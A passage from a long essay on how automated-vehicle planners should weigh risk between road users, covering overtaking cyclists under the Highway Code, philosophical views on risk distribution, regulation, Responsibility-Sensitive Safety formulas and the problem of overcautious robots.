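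These percentages are based on different starting amounts, so they don't show by themselves how much danger moved from one person to another. A planner that minimises collective risk would also be expected to score well on collective risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues report estimated risks rather than simulated injuries, so a faulty estimate would affect both the driving and the score.

The estimates depend on several assumptions. The group set other road users' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, the same for everyone in a scenario, because software that predicts how a car looks to other people is still at an early stage. They also simplified the severity model in a way that probably understates the differences between viewpoints. As in Munich, the other road users never reacted. The scenarios covered junctions, merging and a motorway, so they are a limited test of a planner that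 would have to pass cyclists.

The planner also has no separate term for fairness. Its collective setting adds up everyone's estimated risk with equal weight. This avoids levelling down, because extra risk to anyone always makes a path's score worse. But a path that puts a risk of 2 on the cyclist scores the same as one that puts a risk of 1 each on the cyclist and the oncoming driver. Many people would prefer the second, and a planner can act on that preference only if its cost function specifies how much extra total risk to accept for a fairer division.

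## Why proportionality is hard to write down

With either ranked rules or cost functions, somebody must still decide how much risk to one person is acceptable for the sake of another person's safety or time. A risk, or a breach of a rule, is proportionate when it is no greater than its purpose justifies. Courts, particularly in Germany and in European human rights law, usually test this by asking whether the act serves a legitimate aim, whether there is a less harmful way to achieve it, and whether the gain is worth the harm. A driver stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line answers all three questions in a second or two, but planning software needs different information for each.

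### Three tests for crossing a line

Getting past a cyclist is a legitimate aim, but overtaking doesn't always achieve it. If cars are queuing at traffic lights 150 metres ahead, the cyclist will catch up there and the car will have gained nothing. To predict this, a planner needs a forecast for the whole street, but the Munich planner looks only two seconds ahead. A planner also needs a list of legitimate aims. An ambulance on its way to a patient has a better reason to cross the line than a taxi with a bored passenger, but a cost function with a single weight on travel time doesn't distinguish between the two journeys.

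The search for a less risky option causes a different problem, because waiting is nearly always safer than overtaking and a test based only on risk would forbid nearly all overtaking. Courts avoid this result by considering only alternatives that would achieve the aim about as well. Suppose the solid line ends in 200 metres. A car that follows a 10 mph cyclist to that point loses about 30 seconds compared with a car doing 30 mph. Somebody has to decide whether arriving 30 seconds later counts as achieving the aim "about as well". The planner also has to generate the option of waiting for the line to end. Otherwise it will compare overtaking now with following the cyclist indefinitely. And a manoeuvre that is less risky for the cyclist may be more risky for an oncoming driver, so somebody also has to specify whose risk counts.

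The last test requires deciding how much each consideration should count against the others, and there can be many. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) draws on interviews with experts about everyday situations with no obvious right answer. It sorts the reasons they gave for how a car should behave into thirteen categories, including safety, fairness, legal compliance and cultural norms. Several experts valued traffic law because it sets a clear standard where the ethics are uncertain. That is a good reason to follow the law in most cases, but it doesn't help much when the law requires the driver to judge what is necessary.

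### The Highway Code's exception

Under rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code, drivers must not cross the nearer of two white lines if it is solid, with a few exceptions. A driver may cross "if necessary, provided the road is clear" to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle that is travelling at 10 mph or less. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency reprints the rule in *Lines and lane markings on the road*.

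Since 2022, Rule 163 of the Highway Code has recommended leaving at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. Drivers should also be sure they have room to finish overtaking before they start, and *Using the road*, the part of the Code that covers overtaking, advises them to hold back if in doubt. Rule H1, added in the same revision, introduced a hierarchy of road users in which the people in charge of vehicles that can do the most harm bear the greatest responsibility for reducing the danger to others, although everyone still has to take care.

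These rules differ in how easily an engineer can turn them into software.

| Rule | Nearest form in software | What the designer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 129, crossing a solid line | A constraint with an exception | When crossing is "necessary" and what counts as "clear" |
| 163, passing distance | A constraint up to 30 mph, and a cost above it | How much more room to leave at 40 or 50 mph |
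| H1, hierarchy of road users | A weight | How much more the danger to a cyclist should count |

Rule 129 combines all three tests. It lists the legitimate aims as permitted purposes. Under the word "necessary", a driver has to consider whether there is a less risky way, and the speed limit sets in advance when the gain is worth the risk.

### A cyclist at 11 mph

At 11 mph the exception no longer applies. Suppose a car doing 30 mph has to gain 25 metres on a cyclist to get from a safe distance behind to a safe distance in front. The table shows how much road the car needs. The last column adds the distance an oncoming car at 60 mph would cover in the same time.

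| Cyclist's speed | Time to pass | Distance the car covers | Clear road needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.8 seconds | 37 metres | 112 metres |
| 11 mph | 2.9 seconds | 39 metres | 118 metres |
| 20 mph | 5.6 seconds | 75 metres | 225 metres |

Some limit on the cyclist's speed makes sense, because a car doing 30 mph takes twice as long to pass a cyclist riding at 20 mph as one riding at 10. But the difference between 10 and 11 mph is small. Passing the faster cyclist takes six more metres of clear road, and the driver has nearly as much reason to overtake, since staying behind for a mile of solid line would add about three and a half minutes to the trip instead of four.

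The car therefore stays behind the cyclist at 11 mph if the exception is written as a constraint. It also can't pass within its lane, which is 3.5 metres wide. If the cyclist's outer elbow is a metre from the kerb, a car 1.8 metres wide needs 4.3 metres to pass with 1.5 metres of room.

The planner can only estimate the cyclist's speed. If the estimate is 9.6 mph, with a typical error of half a mile an hour, there is about a one-in-five chance that the cyclist is over the limit. The Code doesn't specify how sure a driver has to be, because nobody expects drivers to think in those terms. The cyclist may also speed up from 9 to 11 mph while the car is alongside, when pulling back would be more dangerous than carrying on.

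If crossing the line carries a penalty in the planner's calculations, the planner can overtake at 11 mph when the road is clear far enough ahead. It would then follow the rule's purpose more closely than its numerical limit, since the main danger of crossing is a car that the driver can't see in time. But it would also break the law by design.

Human drivers rely on discretion. In November 2023 a driver wrote to the motoring website Honest John about long queues behind cyclists on a road with double white lines. Some people crossed the lines anyway, and he hoped that a police officer who saw him do it would use common sense. Ross (2023), in *Can you overtake cyclists on double white lines?*, replied by quoting rule 129 of the Highway Code, which lets drivers cross the line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear. Probably no one would prosecute a driver who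 misjudges 11 mph as 10 on a quiet road, but a company that programs its whole fleet to cross at 11 mph has adopted a written policy of breaking the law.

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, examine what it would take to let automated vehicles break traffic rules for the sake of safety, such as those against speeding and mounting the pavement. A safety exception would cover a car that mounts the pavement to let an ambulance through, but it wouldn't allow the car behind the cyclist to break a rule to overtake, because waiting is safer and overtaking only saves time.

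### Whether many small delays can justify a risk

If a rule gives weight to time, many people's small delays can together outweigh a risk to one person. Suppose the road is clear, so that passing wide endangers only the cyclist, whose risk rises from 0.05 per million manoeuvres to 0.25. At the official American values for preventing a death and saving an hour, avoiding the added risk is worth $1.88, and half a minute of one person's time is worth 11 cents. The rule would therefore make a car with one passenger wait but let an automated bus with 17 passengers overtake, even if we assume that the bus would hit the cyclist no harder than a car would. The cyclist is in the same danger from both vehicles, and nobody on the bus would lose more than half a minute by waiting.

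Many philosophers reject this kind of addition. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines a driver who must risk either permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or setting off a rock slide that would destroy a thousand parked cars. He thinks the driver should risk the rock slide. He proposes minimising the sum of expected harms, but leaving out harms that are too slight to compete with the most serious ones at stake. A half-minute delay seems far too slight to compete with a fractured skull, so the bus should wait no matter how many people are on it.

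Taken literally, that principle would also stop most traffic, since every journey faster than walking pace puts other people at some risk of death to save time. Defenders of adding can point out that the cyclist faces an extra 0.2-in-a-million risk of a fractured skull, and that people accept risks of that size for their own convenience whenever they cross a road without walking to the nearest crossing. The disagreement is about whether a tiny chance of a grave injury should be treated as a grave harm or a minor one. Kauppinen deliberately leaves his principle rough, so it doesn't settle this.

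For a fleet, the chance of a collision is no longer tiny. Five million such passes with one passenger each would save about 42,000 hours of travel time and cause two extra collisions with cyclists. The company can't know which cyclists its cars will hit, but it can be fairly confident that they will hit some. It would have to tell those cyclists that its cars injured them in order to save each passenger half a minute.

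The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also works to that person's advantage. A cyclist who often takes the bus has more reason to accept being overtaken by one than a cyclist who never does. This middle position seems closer to how people think about traffic than either adding up all the risks and benefits or refusing to add them at all. But the justification then depends on how risks and benefits are distributed over years of journeys, while a planner handles one cyclist at a time, without information about their other journeys.

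### Whether those who bring danger should bear more of it

A weight can also make one person's risk count more than another's. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey argues that companies should program automated vehicles to spread road risks as equally as possible, unless they have a compelling moral reason not to. One such reason is that an unequal division would reduce total harm. Because Berkey's principle puts reducing injuries first, it avoids the levelling down that the Munich planner's equality term can reward.

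Another reason is that road users create different amounts of danger. Pedestrians endanger nobody just by using the road, and cyclists endanger others only slightly, but anyone who travels by car puts other people at risk of serious injury. Berkey finds it plausible that people who introduce a danger for their own benefit should bear more of it. He suggests that it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian, even if that is the only way to protect several passengers from very serious harm. This view is hard to reconcile with giving priority to reducing total harm, but it is close to the reasoning behind the Highway Code's hierarchy.

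People in automated vehicles could reasonably reply that, if these vehicles are safer than human drivers, their passengers have made the road less dangerous for everyone and could claim a larger share of the benefit. Berkey would accept this if everybody could afford to switch. He expects automated vehicles to be a luxury at first, so a car that favoured its passengers would move risk from richer people to poorer ones who still drive themselves. He grants that cheap taxi rides could change this. Current services mostly sell rides instead of cars, so his argument depends partly on fares.

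Kauppinen argues that the user of an automated vehicle should by default bear more risk than an innocent bystander. In his example, a well-maintained car goes out of control through no fault of its owner, Jerry, and can either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or take Jerry into a ravine. Unlike the sunbather, Jerry chose to use a machine that he knew might endanger somebody. Kauppinen suggests that software could reflect this small difference by drawing lots, perhaps with a four-in-five chance of putting Jerry's life at risk and a one-in-five chance of risking the sunbather's.

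Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whom Kauppinen cites, object that the user of a car that crashes acted no differently from other users and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck frees the user from blame but doesn't make it fair to shift the burden to a bystander. This is persuasive for an owner who could have taken the train, but less so for a blind passenger who has no other way to get to work. Kauppinen's own account makes an exception for people whose alternatives were unreasonably burdensome, so a planner would need information about why each passenger was in the car.

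The principle is also hard to apply to the automated car behind the cyclist. If it passes wide while another car is approaching, both cars bring danger to the road, but only the automated car's passenger gains from the pass. By Kauppinen's reasoning, that passenger should bear more of the risk than the oncoming driver. But a head-on crash hurts both equally, so steering differently can't shift the risk onto the passenger. The car can spare the oncoming driver only by waiting, and a planner that gives enough weight to time won't wait, even if it also gives weight to its passenger's risk.

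### Whether careless people should be protected less

Suppose three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can hit them or swerve onto the footpath, where one man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she should not swerve, although that means risking three lives instead of one. He argues that the students created the danger by being reckless, and that it would be unfair to make someone else bear the risk. He does not mean that they deserve to be hurt.

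In a second case, the three are marathon runners, and a misleading sign has sent them onto an open road. They had good reason to believe the road was closed, so they have the same claim to protection as the man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks the driver should now swerve to save the larger number. The two cases might look almost identical from the front of a truck.

On this account, a person is responsible only if they were in a position to know that the action was dangerous, had a reasonable alternative and acted voluntarily. Sensors can't detect any of these conditions directly. Kauppinen thought it would be quite impossible for automated vehicles of the near future to judge responsibility, though he was writing when they still sometimes misread traffic lights. Today's models can interpret far more of a scene, but even a perfect view of somebody running into the road doesn't show whether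 they are drunk, lost or escaping from an attacker. Kauppinen accepts that human drivers can't always tell either, but he thinks they are usually better at it. He concludes that this counts against using automated vehicles around many people, although a large enough reduction in injuries could outweigh it.

Whatever a car's sensors can detect, there is a case for ignoring carelessness, because everyone is inattentive at times and a severe injury is out of all proportion to a moment's inattention. Kauppinen can answer that somebody has to be hurt in his examples, so protecting a careless person means hurting a careful one.

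That answer applies only to unavoidable crashes. In ordinary driving, a cyclist who wobbles while looking at a phone is more likely to swerve, so a good driver leaves more room. A planner that multiplies probability by harm will do the same, because the cyclist's risk has gone up. The responsibility term in the Munich planner has the opposite effect, because it gives less weight to the risk of a person at fault. The term might be fair when somebody must be hurt, but in ordinary driving it would make the car less careful around the people who most need care.

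### Whether moral judgement can be written down

Some philosophers doubt that any choice of weights could be right. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argued that a good person's moral outlook can't be reduced to a set of rules. He thought that however carefully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will sooner or later give an obviously wrong result, and that recognising this takes the judgement the rules were supposed to replace. Goodall gives the example of Asimov's First Law, which, read literally, would forbid a car to brake hard to avoid a collision, because braking might give the passengers whiplash.

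Jonathan Dancy argues that the same consideration can count for an action in one situation and against it in another. Staying behind a cyclist is usually considerate, but on a long climb, with a queue building up and a nervous rider who keeps looking back, overtaking may be more considerate.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied these ideas to machines, mainly weapons, in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015). They argue that software can't exercise moral judgement because it can only follow what somebody has codified, and moral judgement can't be codified. They add that even a machine that always chose correctly would not be acting for the right reasons. This second point probably matters less to the cyclist than the gap does.

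Legal rules have a milder version of this problem. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or toy cars. Hart called this the open texture of rules. He thought it was unavoidable, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined.

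The exception in Rule 129 also leaves cases out. It covers a bicycle at 9 mph but doesn't mention an electric scooter at the same speed. Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the Highway Code doesn't yet recognise such vehicles. A human driver would treat the scooter like a bicycle, and a judge could ask what the exception is for. A planner that follows the rule as a constraint will apply the exception only to the vehicles its designers listed.

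Proportionality is hard to write down because many features of a scene can affect which action is right, even though a planner chooses only a path and a speed, often in a mapped area. If twenty yes-or-no features could matter, such as whether a cyclist is a child or an ambulance is behind, there are more than a million combinations. Driving is still much easier than advising a dying patient's family, partly because a planner can usually slow down when it is unsure. This works well where waiting harms nobody, and waiting behind an 11 mph cyclist takes only a few minutes, but a slow car can also tempt the drivers behind it into a dangerous overtake.

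Another reply is that McDowell's argument is aimed at rules without exceptions, whereas a weight can be outweighed by others. This doesn't fully answer Dancy, because a fixed weight always counts in the same direction. Designers can let the weight on staying behind a cyclist vary with the gradient, the queue and the rider's behaviour, but they have to think of each factor in advance. A neural network could learn such patterns from examples, but then nobody would have written the balance down, and people could check it only by watching what the car did and judging each case, which is roughly what McDowell would have predicted.

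The argument shows that any written balance will sometimes be wrong, but not that it will be wrong more often than human drivers are. The drivers in Portland who left Black pedestrians waiting longer were also using unwritten judgement, and a crude rule to stop for anyone at the crossing would have treated those pedestrians better.

### What regulators ask for

Germany's Ethics Commission produced an early code of twenty rules for automated driving in 2017. Under the code, human life takes priority over animals and property. Victims may not be set off against one another, although programming that reduces the overall number of injuries may be justifiable. People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't, which is close to what Berkey and Kauppinen argue. The commission also concluded that genuine dilemmas between one life and another depend too much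 on the situation to be standardised. A 2021 amendment to German road traffic law adopted the priority of human life and the code's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics.

None of this determines how much room a car should leave a cyclist. A European Commission expert group came closer in 2020. Its fifth recommendation is to redress inequalities in vulnerability, so that cars adapt to vulnerable road users rather than the other way round. Under its sixth, a car's behaviour in a crash can be ethical if it results from how the car continuously distributes risk in ordinary driving, in pursuit of safety and of equality between categories of road users. This treats everyday risk and crashes as one problem, and the Munich group built its planner along these lines. But the recommendations contain no weights, so a planner that doubles the weight on cyclists' risk and one that multiplies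 it by ten could both comply.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles framed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It also requires that these vehicles make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, proposes ten principles and sets the standard as matching a careful and competent driver. The department argues that this is already well above the average, which includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Members of the public in its workshops found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous.

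Under the principles, cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards early, behave predictably and interact safely with other people, particularly those most at risk. The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British fleets will be too small for some time to give statistically reliable figures, some police forces keep patchy records, and collisions can be counted only after the government has authorised a vehicle.

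Under the sixth draft principle, cars should improve safety for all, which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose that after a fleet arrives in a town, serious injuries to people in cars fall from 100 a year to 40, while those to cyclists rise from 20 to 22. The total has nearly halved. Whether the 10% increase for cyclists is disproportionate depends on what it is compared with. Two more injuries look like a small increase beside the 60 avoided, but a large one to cyclists, who gained nothing. Elsewhere in the same document, the department writes that better safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. That aim is stricter than the draft principle because it would rule out even a small increase.

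The definition of "group" also matters, because cyclists as a whole could become safer while those on one narrow road that the fleet uses all day are in more danger than before. Berkey claims that minimising total harm tends to spread risk evenly, but he notes a similar exception for people who always travel the same road in the same direction, as many commuters do.

The department has not finalised the statement. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm CMS. By October the department was analysing the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, as techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* explains. techUK, a trade association, supports the draft, including the decision to avoid numerical targets, but wants further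 guidance on what it means. It also wants the government to judge classes of behaviour "proportionately and in context". Clinch and Chamberlayne want firmer wording. They argue that being "considerate around" vulnerable road users sounds like a lower standard than careful and competent driving, and that cars should be required to minimise risk rather than only seek to do so.

Firmer wording alone would not make the principles precise. Ministers must have "particular regard" to all ten when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, but the draft does not rank or weight the principles. The minister has to balance them much as the designer of a cost function would, but nobody has to write down the weights.

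### Writing rules for code

Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Lando Kirchmair, who is also one of the Munich planner's critics, think this is the wrong kind of regulation. Their argument appears in the abstract accompanying *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025), a seminar notice from SAFER, a Swedish traffic safety centre. They analysed how EU and German rules would apply to three traffic scenarios with conflicting ethical, legal and practical claims, and found the rules incomplete and too vague to guide or limit a vehicle's behaviour in any meaningful way. The rules are written for people, who can interpret abstract language, while a planner works with numbers, imperfect perception and probabilities. If regulators don't translate the rules into terms a planner can use, manufacturers will, and the three researchers argue that private companies should not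 make ethical decisions with such consequences for public safety.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), which covers EU, German and British rules, describes "safety" and "risk" as terms that everyday language leaves open to interpretation. A company and a cyclist can both ask for less risk but want cars that behave differently, because the company means a lower total risk and the cyclist means a lower chance of being hit.

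The British answer would be that regulators can examine driving instead of reading code. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already helped to adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. This makes sense for visible faults, such as drifting out of lane or ignoring a sign, but it works poorly for judging how a vehicle divides risk between road users, which Geisslinger found hard to see in any single scenario. Annual monitoring might reveal this later, but the department expects to have too little data for firm statistical conclusions in the short to medium term.

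Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair are right that vague rules leave the decision to manufacturers, but precise rules cause problems too. The 10 mph limit in rule 129 is about as close to code as traffic law gets, and it lets a car overtake one cyclist but makes it wait behind another who is just as easy to pass. A regulator could avoid that by setting an exchange rate instead of a speed, for example the most risk a car may add to a cyclist for each minute it saves. The public could then see the number and argue about it.

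Companies could still comply with the same number and drive differently, because some planners predict further ahead than others. A planner that assumes cyclists hold a steady course also calculates a lower risk of passing a cyclist than one that allows for swerving. To make the exchange rate mean the same thing in every car, the regulator would also have to specify how to estimate risk, including which mistakes by other people the planner must account for.

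## Expecting other people to behave unexpectedly

When a ball rolls out from between two parked cars, a careful driver slows down, because a child may be running after it. The same driver passes dozens of adults on the pavement without slowing, although any of them could step into the road. Planning software has to make the same distinction, because every risk it calculates includes the probability of a collision, which depends on its predictions of what other people will do.

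Designers have to decide which behaviour is reasonably foreseeable, meaning what a driver must be ready for from others. This includes some mistakes and offences, but not all. If the planner had to allow for everything a person could physically do, the car would hardly move, but if it allowed only for rule-following behaviour, the car could hit a child running into the road after a ball. A cyclist swerving round a pothole is clearly foreseeable, while one turning round and riding straight at the car isn't. An adult stepping off the kerb while reading a phone is harder to classify.

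### Relying on others to obey the rules

German courts established the reliance principle (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*) for human drivers long before anyone wrote driving software. Under this principle, road users may normally trust others to obey the traffic rules. For example, a driver with a green light can cross a junction without checking that every car on the side road will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues treat this as a fundamental idea behind traffic rules, with the condition that people can rely on others to behave correctly if they behave properly themselves.

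The principle has limits. *Der Vertrauensgrundsatz*, a University of Bonn chapter for law students, explains that owners of things other people are especially likely to misuse, such as weapons and explosives, can't simply trust strangers to leave them alone. German law treats cars the same way, so drivers have to secure them when they get out.

The most important limit here concerns people who can't be expected to follow the rules. Section 3 of Germany's road traffic regulations, as reprinted by the German Red Cross branch DRK Landesverband Saarland, requires drivers to adapt their speed to the road, traffic, visibility and weather. They must also slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help, so as not to endanger them.

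Austria has written the reliance principle into law, as JUSLINE's *§ 3 StVO 1960* shows. Everyone may trust others to follow the rules unless they have to assume that the other person is a child, is blind or partially sighted with a white stick or yellow armband, or has an obvious physical impairment. The exceptions also cover anyone whose conspicuous behaviour shows that they can't understand the dangers of traffic or act on that understanding.

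These exceptions are clear to a human reader, but to apply them a car must recognise which people they cover. Suppose the software estimates a 30% chance that a short person at the kerb is a child. The Austrian wording doesn't specify whether that is enough for a driver to "have to assume" it. A rule that treated everyone under 1.5 metres as a child would slow the car for some adults and miss many tall twelve-year-olds.

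The exceptions also require the car to take account of age. This need not conflict with Germany's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, because a planner can assign a six-year-old a higher probability of running into the road without counting the child's injury as worse than an adult's. A company that removed age from its software to avoid discrimination would make it harder for its cars to give children the extra care that section 3 requires.

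### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to turn reasonable expectations into formulas is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others.

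RSS doesn't promise that a car will never be in a collision. A car in the middle of a busy motorway, with others on every side, can't stop one of them from driving into it, and the only way to rule that out is to stay in the car park. The aim is narrower: the car should never cause a collision, and it should be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors express this in five rules:

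1. Don't run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Don't cut in dangerously in front of others.
3. Don't insist on your right of way when somebody is already in your path.
4. Take extra care where you can't see well.
5. Avoid any crash you can, as long as doing so doesn't cause a different one.

They then give each rule a mathematical form. For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they calculate the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane:

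d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind, v_f is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the time the car behind takes to respond. The formula covers the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes only at b. The first three terms give the distance it needs to stop. The last term is the distance the car in front covers if it brakes at B, the hardest braking that the car behind must allow for. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

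Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the car behind has a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a braking rate of 4 m/s².

| Hardest braking expected from the car in front | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21.0 metres |
| 8 m/s² | 25.7 metres |
| 10 m/s² | 28.5 metres |
| No limit (the car in front stops dead) | 39.8 metres |

The cars and the road are the same in every row. Only the assumed behavior of the car in front changes, and that alone nearly doubles the gap from the first row to the last.

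A wrong expectation can cause a crash. If the car behind leaves 21.0 metres and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind needs another 4.7 metres to stop and hits the other car at about 22 km/h. This worst case assumes that the car behind brakes at only 4 m/s². Most cars could brake harder and might still stop in time. RSS, though, allows the car behind to rule out such hard braking by the driver in front.

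The choice of B also affects how risk is divided between road users. A longer gap protects the people in front, but it takes up road space and gives other drivers room to cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set these numbers, because they define what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar point in terms of duties. It describes RSS as an obligation not to drive aggressively combined with a permission to drive assertively, and argues that the line between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

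The main attraction of RSS is that engineers can prove things about it. When the gap becomes too small, the car behind must respond within time ρ and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it does so and the car in front brakes no harder than B, it will never hit that car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks this part of the model with a theorem prover, software that verifies each step of a proof. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors go further and argue that if everyone on the road followed all the rules, there would be no collisions at all. But children do not follow the rules, and no proof can establish how hard the driver in front will brake.

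### Where another person could be

RSS extends the same approach to pedestrians. For somebody standing on a residential street, it accounts for every direction they could move in. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the person could cover 50 centimetres before stopping, so a car must be able to stop before it comes that close. For somebody running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the distance at roughly 15 metres with the same settings. The calculation above gives only about five metres, so the 15-metre figure may be a mistake.

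The car must allow for a pedestrian stepping into the road when the pedestrian has priority, as on a residential street. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car has priority, so it may drive at normal speed and assume that the person will stay on the pavement. It must still brake if the person steps out while it has room to stop, but it isn't responsible for the collision if they step out too late for that.

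The 2017 paper's approach is close to the reliance principle, but without its exceptions. Priority depends only on the type of road and the traffic lights, so a four-year-old at a red light is treated the same as an adult. Designers could give children different settings, but they would first have to notice that the law treats children differently.

A reachable set is a more general way to describe what someone might do. It is the area they could get to within a given time. The Munich planner already uses these sets to assign responsibility for a possible collision. They can also serve as constraints that keep the car out of any area another person could reach.

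The area a pedestrian could physically reach grows quickly. A pedestrian accelerating from a standstill at 2 m/s² can be one metre away after one second and four metres away after two seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in those two seconds and needs about 21 metres to stop, even with a half-second response and hard braking. If the car had to avoid every place a pedestrian could reach, it could not travel at 50 km/h on any street with people near the kerb.

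Legally reachable sets exclude places where a person isn't supposed to go, so the car ignores adults on the pavement, even one who is reading a phone with a foot over the kerb. A careful driver would do something between ignoring that adult and allowing for everywhere they could physically go. Software could include the German exceptions by using the physical set for children and visibly frail people and the legal set for everybody else. But it would again have to recognise who belongs in the first group, and whether the car braked would depend on whether the software took somebody for twelve or sixteen.

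Neither set helps with the ball, because there is nobody to draw a set around until the child appears, and the ball itself is harmless. The planner has to account for the fact that balls on streets often have children behind them, a fact about people that can't be derived from the laws of motion.

In 2022 the IEEE, an international association of engineers, published IEEE 2846, a standard on these expectations. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model needs to include in common situations, such as how hard the car in front might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. The standard doesn't set the values, so two companies could both follow it while one assumes braking of 6 m/s² and the other 8 m/s², and their cars would leave different gaps.

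### The child behind the parked car

Drivers who hit someone often say they couldn't see the person. As Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors point out, the usual reply is that the driver should have been more careful. They therefore had to define how careful a car must be about people it can't see.

RSS lets the car rule out "unreasonable situations", such as hidden vehicles going faster than a set limit. If the car had to assume that every hidden spot contained somebody moving as fast as possible towards its path, it could never pull out past a building at a junction, because another car might be coming from behind the building at any speed. The car may also assume that a hidden pedestrian, such as a child behind a parked car, won't suddenly run out. Once the child is visible, the car must respond properly, but it isn't responsible for having driven past at normal speed.

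This gives the car nearly the same excuse that the human driver wasn't allowed. The framework does allow a stricter rule, because the speed the car assumes for a hidden road user can depend on the place. A regulator could require cars to allow for running children outside schools. The cars would then have to slow down by an amount that can be calculated.

If a car has to stop within a distance D, its highest safe speed is

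v = √(b²ρ² + 2bD) − bρ

where b is its braking and ρ is its response time. The table uses a response time of 0.5 seconds and hard braking of 7 m/s². The last column shows how long the car would take to drive down a 200-metre street at that speed.

| Distance within which the car must stop | Highest safe speed | Time for 200 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 49 km/h | 15 seconds |
| 10 metres | 32 km/h | 23 seconds |
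| 4 metres | 17 km/h | 42 seconds |
| 2 metres | 10 km/h | 70 seconds |

A car at 32 km/h can stop for a child who runs out ten metres ahead. If the child runs out four metres ahead, the car hits the child before it begins to brake, because it travels 4.4 metres during its half-second response time.

Even a slow-moving car can't stop in time for a child who steps out right in front of the bumper. Whatever speed the designers choose, they accept some chance of hitting a child, and reducing that chance means slower travel for everyone on the street. German drivers must also be able to stop within the stretch of road they can see, but this rule doesn't determine which speed to choose, because the road ahead may be clear for 100 metres while a child is hidden behind a van four metres away.

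The car can sometimes move away from the parked cars so that its sensors reach further into the gaps between them. This gives it more time to brake but puts it closer to oncoming traffic. The trade-off is the same as when giving a cyclist more room, except that there may be nobody between the parked cars to benefit.

### Cars that are too careful

A planner that allows for too many surprises may not move at all. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The further ahead a robot predicts, the less certain its predictions of where people will be, until the places they might be cover every path in front of it and it stops because no path looks safe. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, who described the problem in 2010, argued that better predictions of each person wouldn't solve it in a dense crowd, because people walk through crowds by making room for one another, and a robot that doesn't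 account for people making room for it will find no gap.

Changing lanes poses a similar difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors describe a driver who changes lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust. In heavy traffic that driver would wait a very long time, so in most societies drivers may expect a little cooperation. A car that stops for everyone is also easy to exploit. The Munich group worry that pedestrians could learn to walk out in front of automated vehicles because they know the vehicles will brake. This is one of the group's reasons for giving less weight to the risk to people at fault.

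Excessive caution can also hurt people. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag. Most seemed to be the fault of other drivers. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious. In one case, a routing error took a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, and the car stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

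In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Of those 48 Waymos, 24 were standing at stop signs or traffic lights, where any driver would have stopped, and only six were yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, so the total is not strong evidence that the cars brake too readily. The review also relies on Waymo's own crash reports, and it doesn't cover delays or near misses.

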